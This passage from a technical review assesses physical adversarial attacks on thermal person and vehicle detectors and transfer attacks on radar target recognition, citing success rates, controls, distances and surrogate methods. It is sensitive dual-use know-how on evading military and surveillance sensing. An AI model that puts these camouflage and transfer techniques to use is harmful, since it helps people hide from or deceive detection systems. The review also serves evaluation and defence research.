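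AdvIB computes its blocks for one image, so a new person or pose may need a new layout. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a single pattern of cool, curved shapes for every wearer. Its program randomly bends, shifts and rescales each candidate pattern, tests it on a set of images, and keeps the one that lowers the detector's average confidence most.

The researchers call their pattern the first universal physical patch attack on infrared detectors, which is doubtful because the bulb board of 2021 and the clothing of 2022 also used single patterns optimised over many pedestrians. The newer work tests the idea more thoroughly. On its original data set, the pattern fooled YOLOv3 62.42% of the time. It averaged 49% on four other data sets, ranging from 34% to 77%, so its effect did not depend entirely on the people and scenes used to compute it.

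Smooth, simple shapes worked best here too. Giving the edges more complicated curves reduced the success rate from 62.42% to between 39% and 47%. More complicated curves can generally reproduce simpler ones, so part of this drop is probably because good shapes were harder to find. Heatmaps of YOLOv3 normally light up on the torso, but they became faint and diffuse with the pattern, which fits the idea that the pattern works by breaking up the body's outline with cool shapes.

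In outdoor tests against YOLOv3, the pattern's overall success rate was 92.59%, falling from 100% at distances up to 6 m to 85.29% at 8.4 m. The researchers took 232 images but did not state how many people wore the patches. This omission matters more than in the other studies because the main claim is that one pattern works for everyone. The researchers also reported no physical comparison with plain patches.

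### The best-controlled trial

Zhu, Huang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 garment, returned to insulating clothing in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (August 2026). They say the earlier garment took seven people 15 days to make, although Wei, Yu and Huang had put the figure at about ten hours. The new one uses separate insulating pieces on the inside of an ordinary-looking coat. To choose where to place the pieces, the team built a three-dimensional model of a person and a coat and covered it with real thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. The program could then use views of the pattern from every side, which a flat design does not allow.

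The target was YOLOv9, a much newer detector. Eight volunteers turned in a full circle at 3, 5 and 7 m from the camera, in 100 videos, half of them indoors. Each was filmed in the computed design, in a coat with the same number of pieces in random positions, and in ordinary clothing. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector missed the wearer.

| Clothing | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors |
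|---|---|---|---|
| Computed positions | 86.38 | 80.11 | 76.85 |
| Random positions | 38.19 | 26.53 | 23.03 |
| Ordinary | 4.65 | 7.12 | 8.38 |

The two altered coats contained the same amount of insulation, so its arrangement must account for most of the gap of more than 50 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence so far that a computed thermal pattern has an effect beyond that of covering part of the body. At 5 m the success rate stayed above 77% from every angle, which the bulb board and HOTCOLD Block could not achieve.

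In digital tests, the success rate rose as the team added pieces of insulation, then fell slightly once the pieces covered too much of the coat, because a pattern needs warm areas as well as cool ones. The pattern also needs to stay in view, so the success rate for standing volunteers was 81.06% when their arms hung at their sides but 60.79% when they crossed them over the front of the coat.

An earlier paper, *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), described clothing meant to fool detectors in both visible and thermal images.

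### Controls, distances and wearers

The table compares the physical tests. Figures marked "AP" are drops in average precision, and the rest are success rates, all in per cent.

| Attack | Detector | Wearers | Distance | Digital | Physical | Plain or random patches in the physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, 2021 | YOLOv3 | "Several" | 3–15 m | AP 64.1 | AP 34.5 | Yes |
| Insulating clothing, 2022 | YOLOv3 | 5 | 3–7 m | AP 87.7 | AP 64.6 | Yes |
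| HOTCOLD Block, 2022 | YOLOv5 | Not stated | Up to 4 m | 40.4 | About 34 to over 90 | No |
| Shaped patch, 2023 | YOLOv3 | Apparently 1 | 4–6 m | 93.6 | 76.7–94.7 | No |
| AdvIB, 2023 | YOLOv3 | Not stated | 3.8–8.6 m | 49.2 | 40.8–100 | No |
| Universal pattern, 2026 | YOLOv3 | Not stated | 4.8–8.4 m | 62.4 | 92.6 | No |
| Clothing from 3D model, 2026 | YOLOv9 | 8 | 3–7 m | 86.4 | 76.9–80.1 | Yes |

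In the three trials with controls, a blank board or a random pattern produced between 30% and 44% of the full effect. In the other four trials, simply covering part of the body may account for a similar or larger share. A plain patch is easy to add to an experiment as a control. *AdvDyn* (2026), which describes a patch with an adjustable surface, uses a black square.

The attacks in the three controlled trials also worked less well in front of a camera than on the computer, as one would expect once a design is made in cloth and the wearer moves. AdvIB and the universal pattern worked much better in front of a camera. Their physical tests may have been easier than their computer tests, with a cooperative wearer in a simple scene instead of strangers in a busy street. The detectors may also have had low confidence in detecting people filmed with an unfamiliar camera, even without patches. Filming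 the same wearers without patches would have shown whether this was so. The two clothing trials included this comparison, and their detectors rarely missed anyone in ordinary clothes.

The digital tests don't cover longer distances either. The tests of the bulb board, HOTCOLD Block, AdvIB and the universal pattern used only images of people more than 120 pixels tall. With the camera that recorded those images, a person 1.75 m tall is 120 pixels tall at about 11 m. A camera with a narrower field of view could show a person at that size from much farther away, so the results might hold at longer distances with that kind of camera. But the tests didn't include people who appear small in the image, as they often do in footage from a drone or a watchtower.

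An attack's success also depends heavily on the detector. Six of the seven trials attacked detectors released by 2020. When Hu and colleagues computed their universal pattern directly against DETR, a detector that uses a transformer to relate distant parts of an image, it succeeded 20.20% of the time on the original data set, compared with 89.91% for the older Faster R-CNN.

A patch with a high success rate per frame may also fail to keep its wearer hidden. At an 80% success rate, the detector finds the wearer in one frame out of five. If its errors were independent between frames, it would have an 89% chance of finding the person at least once in ten frames. The real chance is lower because neighbouring frames are so similar, but a system that follows people through a video could start tracking someone after a single detection. For a guard post, the time until the first detection would be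 a more useful measure than the share of frames missed.

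## Thermal patterns on vehicles, and the limits of range and weather

A vehicle has large flat panels that an attacker can use, but its heat is harder to predict than a person's. Skin stays close to one temperature, while the temperature of a car's bonnet depends on the sun, the wind and when someone last drove the car. Military sensors also search for vehicles from much farther away than the few metres used in most tests on people.

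### Stickers on two real cars

In 2024, Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested thermal attacks on two full-size cars in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*. Earlier researchers had tried such attacks only on model cars. The stickers lower the emissivity of parts of the car's surface from about 0.8 to about 0.1, without heating or cooling the car, so those parts emit less infrared radiation and look dark to a thermal camera.

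As in the 2026 clothing trial, the team covered a three-dimensional model with thermal photographs, this time of a car with its engine running. A program added five dark shapes to the model, rendered it from many directions and adjusted the shapes to lower a detector's confidence. The program treated each shape as the shadow of an imaginary solid object and reshaped that object, which allowed more freedom than adjusting a flat outline. It also randomly varied the outlines, positions and grey levels so that small errors in making the stickers would matter less.

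The detector was Faster R-CNN, which the team had retrained on thermal images of Californian streets. The team filmed two cars of the same model, one black and one white, in open-air and underground car parks on a sunny day at about 25 °C. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector missed the car.

| Car | Engine running | Engine off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Computed stickers | 91.49 | 88.42 |
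| Stickers of random shape | 6.21 | 5.72 |
| No stickers | 0.66 | 1.86 |

The gap between computed and random stickers is about 85 percentage points, compared with just over 50 in the best-controlled clothing trial. If the two sets of stickers covered similar areas, almost all of the effect came from the design. The detector also found the bare cars nearly every time, so the camera and the car parks did not generally prevent detection.

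The sample is smaller than it looks because the 3,688 images came from only 30 videos of about two minutes each, or roughly one image per second. If the videos were split evenly among the six conditions in the table, each condition would have five, all showing the same model of car. Zhu and colleagues also set the confidence threshold at 0.6, and a lower one would probably have revealed some of the hidden cars.

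In the digital tests, the simulated camera was 1 to 8 m from the car and viewed it from every side, from ground level to directly overhead. The stickers fooled Faster R-CNN 96.31% of the time in these tests, and five standard defences lowered this only to between 88.83% and 94.81%. For the real cars, the paper gives only "various angles and distances", with the camera on a tripod 1 to 2 m high. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how a full-size car with stickers would look from a drone.

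The team tested steep views using 1:24 scale toy cars on a turntable. The stickers succeeded 84.86% of the time, but the detector also missed 35.37% of the toys with random stickers and 19.08% of the bare ones. Part of the 84.86% therefore reflects the detector's already poor performance on toys.

How much the design matters also depends on the detector. In the digital tests, the computed stickers fooled six other detectors, which the program had not used, between 73.35% and 95.80% of the time. One of the six, YOLOv3, missed the car 86.52% of the time with computed stickers, 50.00% with random ones and 25.15% with none. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (2025) describes another way to compute vehicle camouflage from many views and extends it to infrared detectors.

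### How the surroundings change the pattern

A surface with low emissivity reflects most of the thermal radiation that reaches it, so its appearance depends heavily on what is around it. Take two patches at the same temperature T, with emissivities ε₁ and ε₂, in surroundings at temperature Tₛ. Subtracting the radiation leaving one from that leaving the other gives

(ε₁ − ε₂) · σ(T⁴ − Tₛ⁴)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The contrast therefore depends on the difference in emissivity and on how much warmer the surface is than its surroundings. The table shows this for two patches at 300 K (27 °C). The first row has both reflecting a cold, clear sky, and the second has both reflecting walls or ground at nearly their own temperature.

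| Surroundings | Apparent temperature, emissivity 0.95 | Apparent temperature, emissivity 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 K | 298 K | 256 K | 42 K |
| 295 K | 300 K | 296 K | 4 K |

The same material thus loses nine-tenths of its contrast when the vehicle is under a roof. The contrast disappears if the surroundings are at the same temperature as the surface, and reverses if they are warmer. A patch at 285 K with an emissivity of 0.1, surrounded by objects at 295 K, looks about 9 K warmer than its neighbour with an emissivity of 0.95. This could happen to a vehicle that has cooled overnight and stands among walls that the morning sun has already warmed.

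The contrast also varies over a single vehicle. The roof and bonnet mostly reflect the sky, while the doors mostly reflect the ground and whatever stands nearby. A pattern computed with one fixed grey level for every sticker will therefore look different on a real car, although the random changes in grey level that Zhu's team used allow for some of this variation.

In an underground car park, the walls and ceiling are usually close to air temperature, so the stickers stand out only if the car is warm. This fits the small drop in success after the engines had been off for an hour, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to less distinct patterns. The stickers should work least well on a car that has stood underground long enough to cool completely. The trial's success rates combine both car parks, so they do not measure that case separately.

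Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, are more optimistic about emissivity. They argue that a change in ambient temperature brightens or darkens the whole pattern but preserves the relative contrast between its materials. They reason that a vehicle is usually warmer than its surroundings, so it emits more radiation than it reflects. Their simulation includes only emitted radiation.

This is a poor approximation for the low-emissivity material. With the example emissivities of 0.90 and 0.15, emission alone would make one material six times as bright as the other at any shared temperature. If both surfaces are at 300 K and reflect surroundings at 295 K, the difference falls to about 5%, because the low-emissivity material reflects five times as much as it emits.

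Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of about 56% against five detectors in simulated snowfields, deserts and cities at night, compared with at most 1.4% for random patches. This difference shows that the arrangement of light and dark areas matters. However, the simulation leaves out reflections that would weaken the contrast, so the results do not show that the contrast would survive a change of surroundings.

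### Sun, wind, rain and engine heat

The sun mainly affects a thermal pattern by warming the vehicle. Suppose a dark panel absorbs 600 watts of sunlight per square metre and loses 15 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air. The panel settles 40 °C above air temperature, or 20 °C above it if a breeze doubles the heat lost per degree.

Huang and colleagues list sunlight, wind and the state of the vehicle among the factors that disturb patterns made by heating or cooling. These factors also affect patterns made with emissivity, because their contrast depends on the temperature of the panel beneath. With surroundings and air at 25 °C, the breeze in the example cuts the contrast between emissivities of 0.8 and 0.1 from 28 K to 14 K. A sunny day is therefore a good time to test emissivity stickers. A clear night can also be good for stickers that face the sky, but an overcast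 night with the engine cold should be a poor time to test them.

Rain may be worse, but neither the car trial nor *AdvDyn*, which describes a patch with adjustable emissivity, reports a test in it. A film of water a tenth of a millimetre thick is almost opaque to the radiation that most thermal cameras record, and its emissivity is about 0.96. A continuous film would give the sticker and the paint nearly the same emissivity and hide the pattern until the surface dried. Separate drops would hide only part of it. Rain also cools the whole vehicle toward one temperature, which weakens any pattern. Dew, mud and dust, which are common on military vehicles in the field, could have similar effects.

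Engine heat helps an attacker by keeping the panels warmer than their surroundings, which preserves the contrast of the stickers, but it also creates bright areas that the detector may recognise. An armoured vehicle has a hot exhaust, and its tracks and wheels warm up as it drives, so a design computed for one state of the vehicle also has to work in the others. In a mild test of this, stickers that Zhu and colleagues had designed for a running engine still worked an hour after it stopped.

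### A patch that changes with the scene

If a fixed pattern works in only some surroundings, an attacker might use one that can change. *AdvDyn*, published in October 2026 by researchers mostly at China's National University of Defense Technology, describes a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage. The team's stated aim is to help military assets survive on the battlefield, but it tested its patches on people, not vehicles.

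The program designs the patterns to make the network's internal features for the wearer resemble those for the background. In digital tests, the patterns had a success rate of 81.18% against YOLOv5 on public street images and 95.59% on images the team took itself.

Most of the physical tests used fixed patches, which combined two materials of different emissivity in a grid of 48 cells. The team designed one pattern for general use, one for vegetation and one for city streets, and all three succeeded 93–94% of the time indoors. The other tests used the switchable panel. The table gives the outdoor success rates in per cent.

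| Pattern | Fixed patch, vegetation | Fixed patch, city | Switchable panel, vegetation | Switchable panel, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82.42 | 52.78 | – | – |
| For vegetation | 91.18 | 31.03 | 82.35 | 41.67 |
| For city streets | 68.57 | 80.43 | 68.63 | 56.25 |

The fixed patches provide the clearest evidence that the background matters. The pattern designed for vegetation became 60 percentage points less effective when its wearer moved to the city, although its materials and shape had not changed. The team thinks that leaves and buildings activate different features in the network, and that a pattern has to compete with whichever features dominate the scene. Differences in surrounding temperature could also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

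The panel shows that a switchable thermal pattern is feasible, but it worked less well than the fixed patches. The abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, whereas the panel's best result was 82.35%. The 91.18% in the table came from a fixed patch made for that background. In the city, the panel failed in almost half of the images even with the right pattern.

Weak contrast is one likely reason. The panel can change its emissivity by 0.32, and the light and dark cells differed by 2–3 °C in the thermal images. By the formula above, this corresponds to surroundings roughly 6 to 9 °C cooler than the panel. Body heat helps maintain such a difference on a person, but a parked vehicle may have no similar heat source. In the team's digital tests, success fell from 82.44% with the darkest patches to 34.78% with patches of a grey close to the background's. The panel also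 has half as many cells as the fixed patches, a reduction that lowered success by about seven percentage points in a digital test.

The benefit of switching is also smaller than the paper's reported average gain of 13–15%, which compares the right pattern with the wrong one within each scene. By the table's figures, someone who splits their time equally between vegetation and city would succeed about 62% of the time on average by keeping either pattern throughout, and 69% by switching, a gain of seven percentage points. Switching also requires knowing which pattern to show, and the paper lists software that senses the surroundings and chooses a pattern as future work.

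### From metres to kilometres

Indoors, the fixed patches of *AdvDyn* worked 98.2% of the time at 2 m and 90.1% at 8 m. *AdvDyn* also reports that the panel behaved consistently beyond 15 m, and shows example images. These distances are short for military surveillance. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), a camouflaged vehicle in a drone's thermal image is so small that the researchers had to magnify it in the figure.

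A thermal camera 640 pixels wide with a 30-degree view covers 54 m from side to side at a range of 100 m, so each pixel covers about 8 cm. A patch 0.5 m wide is about 75 pixels across at 8 m, 6 pixels at 100 m and 0.6 pixels at 1 km. A vehicle 5 m long still covers 60 pixels at 100 m and 6 pixels at 1 km. If the patch has eight columns of cells, the camera can no longer separate them at 100 m, even though the vehicle is still clear in the image.

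A patch smaller than a pixel still affects the image, but only through its average temperature. At 1 km, the 0.5 m patch fills about a third of one pixel. If the patch looks 42 K colder than the vehicle, that pixel looks roughly 15 K colder. If warmer surroundings reduce the contrast to 4 K, the pixel looks only about 1.5 K colder. Many such patches would make the vehicle look cooler overall, which may help to hide it. This is ordinary thermal camouflage, because a computed pattern has no advantage over plain material once the camera has blurred it away.

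With a longer lens that narrowed the same camera's view to 3 degrees, the patch would be 6 pixels wide at 1 km, the same as at 100 m with the wider view. The lens would have to be about 15 cm across, because 10-micrometre radiation spreads too much when it passes through a smaller opening. Long-range military cameras do use large lenses. A claim that a pattern works or fails at some distance is therefore incomplete without the camera's field of view and number of pixels.

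### RAND's test with a Jeep and a drone

In RAND's drone trial, Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches that work in visible light. They drove a Jeep through a site with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 m). Some patches were on the Jeep and others lay on the ground along its route. The team had full knowledge of the three detectors it attacked, and designed the patches to tolerate changes of scale.

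The digital attack reduced detection almost to zero for all three detectors. The physical attack affected detection only below an altitude of about 100 feet (30 m). The study gives no success rates by altitude, so that limit is a rough observation.

Several differences between the two versions make it hard to attribute the whole loss to distance. In the digital test, the team added patches to images from the data sets the detectors had trained on. The drone footage showed a type of vehicle that was not a class in any of those data sets, and two of the detectors had trained on satellite images of urban areas. Even without a patch, one of those two often labelled the Jeep as a building, though all three detectors still found it as an object in most frames.

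The physical patch also didn't make the vehicle disappear. In the examples from 100 feet, the altitude where the patch had an effect, the detectors split the Jeep into two objects instead of missing it. An analyst who reviewed those detections would still find the vehicle, so the patch failed as a way for an enemy to hide it.

Zhang and colleagues compare their test with a plausible operation in which the aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, 250 km from the target. They estimate that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle. This estimate depends on the camera. The Jeep would be far too small for the drone's camera to see from 250 km, so a sensor used at that range would need much finer resolution, which would also make a smaller patch visible.

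A detector can often recognise a vehicle from its overall shape, but a patch works only if the camera resolves detail within that shape. The attack therefore fails whenever the image is sharp enough to show the shape but too coarse to show the patch's detail, as happened with RAND's patches. A thermal camera often has fewer than half as many pixels along each side as the drone's video camera, which would make patches fail at shorter range, but thermal patterns also tend to be coarser than printed ones, which would help them work from farther away. Only a flight with a thermal camera and a patched vehicle would show which effect is larger.

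### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's other argument against patches on moving vehicles assumes that a patch hides the vehicle from the detector in 99% of frames. Video at 30 frames per second has 100 frames in 3.3 seconds, so the detector still finds the vehicle in one of them on average. Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for clever software to track the vehicle.

They state in a note that the estimate assumes independent errors from frame to frame. If so, the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But neighbouring frames are too similar for the assumption to hold, as with patches on people.

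If each result instead lasts two seconds before the view changes enough to give a new one, the detector still finds the vehicle in 1% of frames, but those frames come in bunches that are 200 seconds apart on average. The vehicle's chance of staying hidden for ten seconds is then 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The two-second figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much RAND's conclusion depends on the frames being independent.

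Correlated errors do not always favour the attacker. Tracking software commonly ignores a single isolated detection as a possible false alarm. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h moves 46 m in 3.3 seconds, so isolated detections that far apart might be hard to connect in traffic, though easy on an empty road. If the detections are bunched into two seconds, the software gets 60 in a row, which is plenty to start a track. Bunching therefore delays the first detection but makes the vehicle easier to follow afterwards.

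Viewing direction also affects how well a patch works. In Zhu and colleagues' digital tests, the stickers worked less well from directly in front and behind and at a distance of 2 m. A drone that stayed at an angle where the stickers work well might miss the car for minutes, but circling the car would soon bring it to an angle where they work less well. Defenders can therefore gain more from moving the sensor than from collecting more frames of the same view.

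The measured success rates are also lower than 99%. At the 91.49% measured in the car trial, a camera taking 30 independent frames per second would detect the car about every 0.4 seconds. If each result lasted two seconds, a run of detections would begin about every 23 seconds. Even then, the car would be difficult to hide for long from a camera that keeps watching, although a sensor that passes once and takes a single image would probably miss it.

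### Heat that upsets the camera itself

An attacker can also disturb a thermal camera without putting anything on the target. In *The Heat is On*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how a hot object elsewhere in the scene disrupts the processing that turns raw measurements into an image. They focused mainly on self-driving cars.

The most important weakness is in equalisation, the step that fits thousands of raw brightness levels into the 256 that a detector usually receives. Cameras normally adjust the contrast to preserve detail, but in scenes with a wide range of temperatures some of them fall back on a simple linear scale:

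grey level = 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Here I is the raw brightness of a pixel, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the scene. Suppose raw brightness rises linearly with temperature, the scene ranges from 10 to 35 °C, and a person appears at 33 °C. The person's grey level is 235. If an object at 240 °C enters the view, that level drops to about 26, and the person nearly blends into the background. In the team's measurements, a heat source at 240 °C reduced a pedestrian's brightness by up to 91%.

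The team tested three cameras and three detectors. With the heat source 5 m from the camera, every detector missed the pedestrian every time in images from two of the cameras, by day and by night. On one of these cameras, however, the team had chosen a contrast setting that triggers the linear scale, to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. In tests from a car moving at 40 km/h, the detectors missed the pedestrian in 93–100% of images from these two cameras and in 43–78% from the third.

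Vehicles were harder to hide than people. In computer tests with two other equalisation methods, the heat source made the detectors miss 66–87% of pedestrians but only 31–65% of cars. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that this is because the detectors were better at finding cars to begin with, and because different parts of a large object lose different amounts of contrast.

The other two weaknesses create false objects. Some cameras regularly recalibrate themselves to remove noise, and a hot object in view during calibration can leave a mark that lasts until the next one, minutes later. Heat can also reflect inside the lens and produce a faint copy of its source on the opposite side of the image. Both effects produced false pedestrians in outdoor tests.

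A burning vehicle could upset the equalisation in the same way, so a military camera needs to handle the problem even without an attacker. The team cut the loss in mean average precision from 50% to 4% by ignoring extreme peaks of heat when setting the grey scale.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues say their experiments were limited mainly to heat sources within 5 m of the camera, because the source was only 10 cm wide. At 1 km it would fill about 1% of a pixel on the 30-degree camera described above, and averaging would remove most of its effect. A fire several metres across would still fill several pixels.

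## How much the attacker must know

Most of the high attack success rates on radar and thermal images come from tests in which the attacker had a copy of the network. An enemy facing a military system would rarely have a copy.

### Weights, training data, design and sensor

The network's weights are the most useful to the attacker, who can use them to test each change on an exact copy before using it. Without the weights, the attacker needs a surrogate network that makes the same mistakes as the target. Knowing the target's training data or design (the number, type and arrangement of its layers) helps the attacker build one.

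Attackers of online services can also send the network many images and study its outputs. An enemy is unlikely to be able to query a military recognition system this way, which leaves the strict form of transfer attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this as an attack in which the attacker sends no queries to the target network while preparing the change.

Attacking radar recognition requires a fourth kind of knowledge, about the sensor and its viewing direction. Two ordinary cameras produce similar images of the same truck, so an attacker can train a useful surrogate on anyone's photographs. But in a radar image, the frequency, resolution and viewing direction determine which scattering centres appear and where. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* adds that, to design a physical change, an attacker must also know the software that forms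 the image and how the target and the ground around it reflect radar.

An attacker can learn some of this by listening for the radar's transmissions, which reveal its frequency and direction. A satellite's orbit also shows where it will look from. The orbit is more useful because it is available in advance, while an aircraft's direction becomes clear only once its radar is on, which may be too late to move a reflector. In the SAIPAS simulation, knowing the exact direction could double the fooling rate of a single reflector, compared with knowing it only to within 45 degrees.

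### RAND's graded experiment

Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a network's weights, training data and design. They used ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a public dataset with ten classes, and the target network was 73% accurate before any attack. They tested full knowledge, no knowledge and three levels in between, each time with the fast gradient sign method.

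| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and design | 65 | 8 |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10 |
| Design only | 58 | 15 |
| Training data only | 57 | 16 |
| None of these | 55 | 18 |

An attacker who knew nothing about the network reduced its accuracy by 85% as much as one who knew everything. Knowing only the design or only the data increased the reduction by two or three percentage points, and knowing both increased it by eight. Also knowing the weights added just two more points, partly because there was little accuracy left to remove. Guessing among ten classes would score 10%.

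To check whether the result was a quirk of the data, the team repeated the no-knowledge attack after heavily blurring the surrogate's training images to simulate a different sensor or resolution. The blur weakened the attack by only two percentage points, leaving the target with 20% accuracy.

Blurring is a mild test of what would happen with radar, because a blurred photograph of a lorry still shows a lorry in the same place, whereas a radar with a different frequency or line of sight produces different bright points. Photographs of everyday objects are also far easier to collect than radar images of a particular tank. The experiment was digital and involved no sensor. Zhang and colleagues warn that results may vary from case to case and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the measurement on the networks it uses.

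### Spare networks and scrambled images

A defender can plan for the theft of a network's weights. Zhang and colleagues describe a defence they call shelved models, in which the defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate network on each, and puts one into service. If there is a credible threat that an enemy has stolen that network's weights, the defender replaces it with another, so the enemy has full knowledge only of a network that is no longer in use.

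This defence gives each network less data to learn from. In RAND's test of an attack with no inside knowledge, a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept 18% accuracy, while networks each trained on a third of the data kept 10–12%. The team concludes that the defence generally does more harm than good unless theft is very likely.

By the paper's figures, a defender with a single network has 8% accuracy if the attacker has the weights and 18% if not. A defender with three shelved networks has 10–12% either way, provided they notice the theft. Shelving networks is therefore better only if the chance of theft is above roughly 60–80%. The threshold may be even higher, because the stolen network is a good surrogate for its replacement, with the same design and training data from the same collection.

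RAND also tried scrambling the pixels of each image in a way the enemy would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective whatever else the enemy knew, but it lowered the network's accuracy by 20%, because scrambling breaks up the patterns among neighbouring pixels that such networks look for.

### Attacks prepared on simulated radar images

In most SAR transfer tests, the surrogate and the target are trained on the same images, usually MSTAR. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) argues that this is unrealistic when a military guards both its networks and its radar images, and proposes a harder setting called synthetic-to-measured. The attackers know their own vehicles, so they can simulate radar images of them and train a surrogate on those. The target is trained on real ("measured") images that the attackers have never seen.

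The researchers tested this on SAMPLE, a data set from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It contains 1,345 real radar images of ten types of military vehicle, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same direction. They trained eleven target networks on the real images and a surrogate, ResNet-18, on the simulated ones. They used PGD to compute a change of up to 16 grey levels per pixel for each simulated image, then added that change to the paired real image.

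The changes fooled the target models 24.97% of the time on average. Changes computed on a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on the real images fooled the ten other designs 51.87% of the time and the surrogate itself 99.63% of the time. Random noise of the same strength fooled the target models less than 0.2% of the time, so even the weakest of these attacks depended on a computed pattern.

These numbers look very different from RAND's. On CIFAR-10, an attacker without the weights lost two points if they still had the design and the data. In the SAMPLE test, an attacker who had the data but neither the weights nor the right design lost 48 points, and one who also lacked the data lost another 27. Knowing the design did not reliably help. Attacks built on the simulated-image ResNet-18 fooled the real-image ResNet-18 only 19.93% of the time, below their average. Attacks built on the newer ConvNeXt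 fooled its real-image counterpart 81.56% of the time, about twice their average.

### Building a better surrogate

The same paper presents a way to recover much of the lost ground. A change transfers when the surrogate's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's. The usual measure of agreement between two gradients g₁ and g₂ is their cosine similarity,

(g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

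which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Attackers cannot calculate the target's gradient, so the method uses a stand-in. It adds random noise to the simulated images and trains the surrogate until its gradients on the clean and noisy versions agree, while it continues to name the vehicles correctly. If the gradient barely changes under noise, it may also survive the differences between a simulated image and a real one.

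The method then changes the surrogate's design by adjusting how smoothly its units respond and how much information bypasses its layers. It keeps the settings with the best average of two scores. The first measures agreement between clean and noisy images. The second measures agreement with the surrogate before the adjustment, which preserves what the surrogate learned about the vehicles.

The table gives average PGD success rates, in per cent, for three surrogates.

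| Surrogate | Trained on real images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated images, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.87 | 24.97 | 47.36 |
| ResNet-34 | 49.57 | 17.63 | 46.10 |
| ConvNeXt | 53.35 | 39.02 | 52.72 |

The last column nearly matches the first, which suggests that keeping the real images secret helps a defender very little. But the first column shows surrogates without the improvement, under a basic attack. With a stronger attack designed to transfer better, ResNet-18 reached 78.67% after training on real images and 56.23% after training on simulated images with the improvement, so secrecy still made a difference of 22 points.

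The improved surrogate was less accurate on real images, falling from 66.47% to 46.82% in repeated trials. Training with noisy images in the ordinary way raised accuracy to 90.91% but lowered the attack's success to 17.56%. An attacker therefore can't choose a surrogate by how well it recognises vehicles, and a defender may face an effective surrogate even if the enemy's recognition network is poor.

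Several features of the test favour the attacker. Each change came from a simulated image with the same vehicle, direction and position as the real one, so the attacker in effect knew exactly where the radar would be. The target networks had trained on the same images that were attacked. The limit of 16 grey levels is also about 12 times the limit at which PGD fooled some MSTAR networks every time.

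Success rates were lower when the researchers used the SMGAA method to add three artificial scattering centres instead of changing pixels freely. On 100 images and four targets, the average success rate was 26.25% with the ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate and 35.25% with the improved one. With full knowledge, three scatterers had fooled MSTAR networks 87.2% of the time. The two data sets differ, but the size of the gap suggests that attacks succeed much less often when the attacker needs both a surrogate and a plausible object.

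Transfer also weakened when the surrogate and the targets were each trained on a different random 70% of their data. Adding speckle to the simulated images or blurring them made little difference, so the researchers suggest that a simulator mainly has to reproduce the vehicle's structure accurately. They left mismatches in viewing direction, image-forming software and vehicle type to future work.

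### Later surrogates and open radar models

Researchers have since looked for surrogates whose adversarial examples transfer better. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) keeps the synthetic-to-measured setting and also trains the surrogate on an artificial, evenly distributed dataset. It reports better transfer than earlier methods across several kinds of attack.

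*MAS-PD* (2025) builds its attack on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and relate each patch to the others. It reports an average success rate of 68.82% against other transformers, compared with 50% or less for rival methods. Against convolutional networks, the older type that most SAR studies use, it reached 67.14%, while the rivals stayed below 40%. A defender therefore cannot rely on using a different type of network from the attacker's. The choice of surrogate still matters. Lemeire and colleagues found that their simulated reflectors fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time when computed on the small network AConvNet, but transferred less well from most other surrogates.

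All these attacks succeed if the target network gives any wrong label. An enemy may want a particular one, such as a truck in place of a missile launcher, and that is harder to transfer because the target network must give the same wrong label as the surrogate. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition*, describe what they believe is the first attempt to cause a chosen error in SAR networks without access to the target network.

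Open foundation models could make an attacker's task easier. These are large networks, such as SARATR-X, trained on a broad collection of images so that others can adapt them. If a military adapted one, an enemy could download the same original model and would then know the design of the military's version and, roughly, many of its weights. Nobody appears to have published an attack that uses an open SAR foundation model as its surrogate. The nearest evidence comes from infrared images, where researchers have attacked several models from the same public family.

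### Models that describe infrared images in words

A vision-language model handles images and text together, so it can name a scene, describe it or answer questions about it. Many such models use a version of CLIP, a pair of networks that measures how well a caption fits an image. To classify an image, the software compares it with one caption per class and picks the class whose caption fits best.

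Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AirflowAttack*, used a CLIP model as the surrogate to compute one faint pattern, shaped like the temperature ripples of turbulent air. They added it to 9,720 aerial and satellite images and tested it on the surrogate and four other models. The pattern changed the top scene label in 48.5% of cases on average across all five models, and in 47.1% across the other four. These rates count changes from each model's original answer, which may have been wrong.

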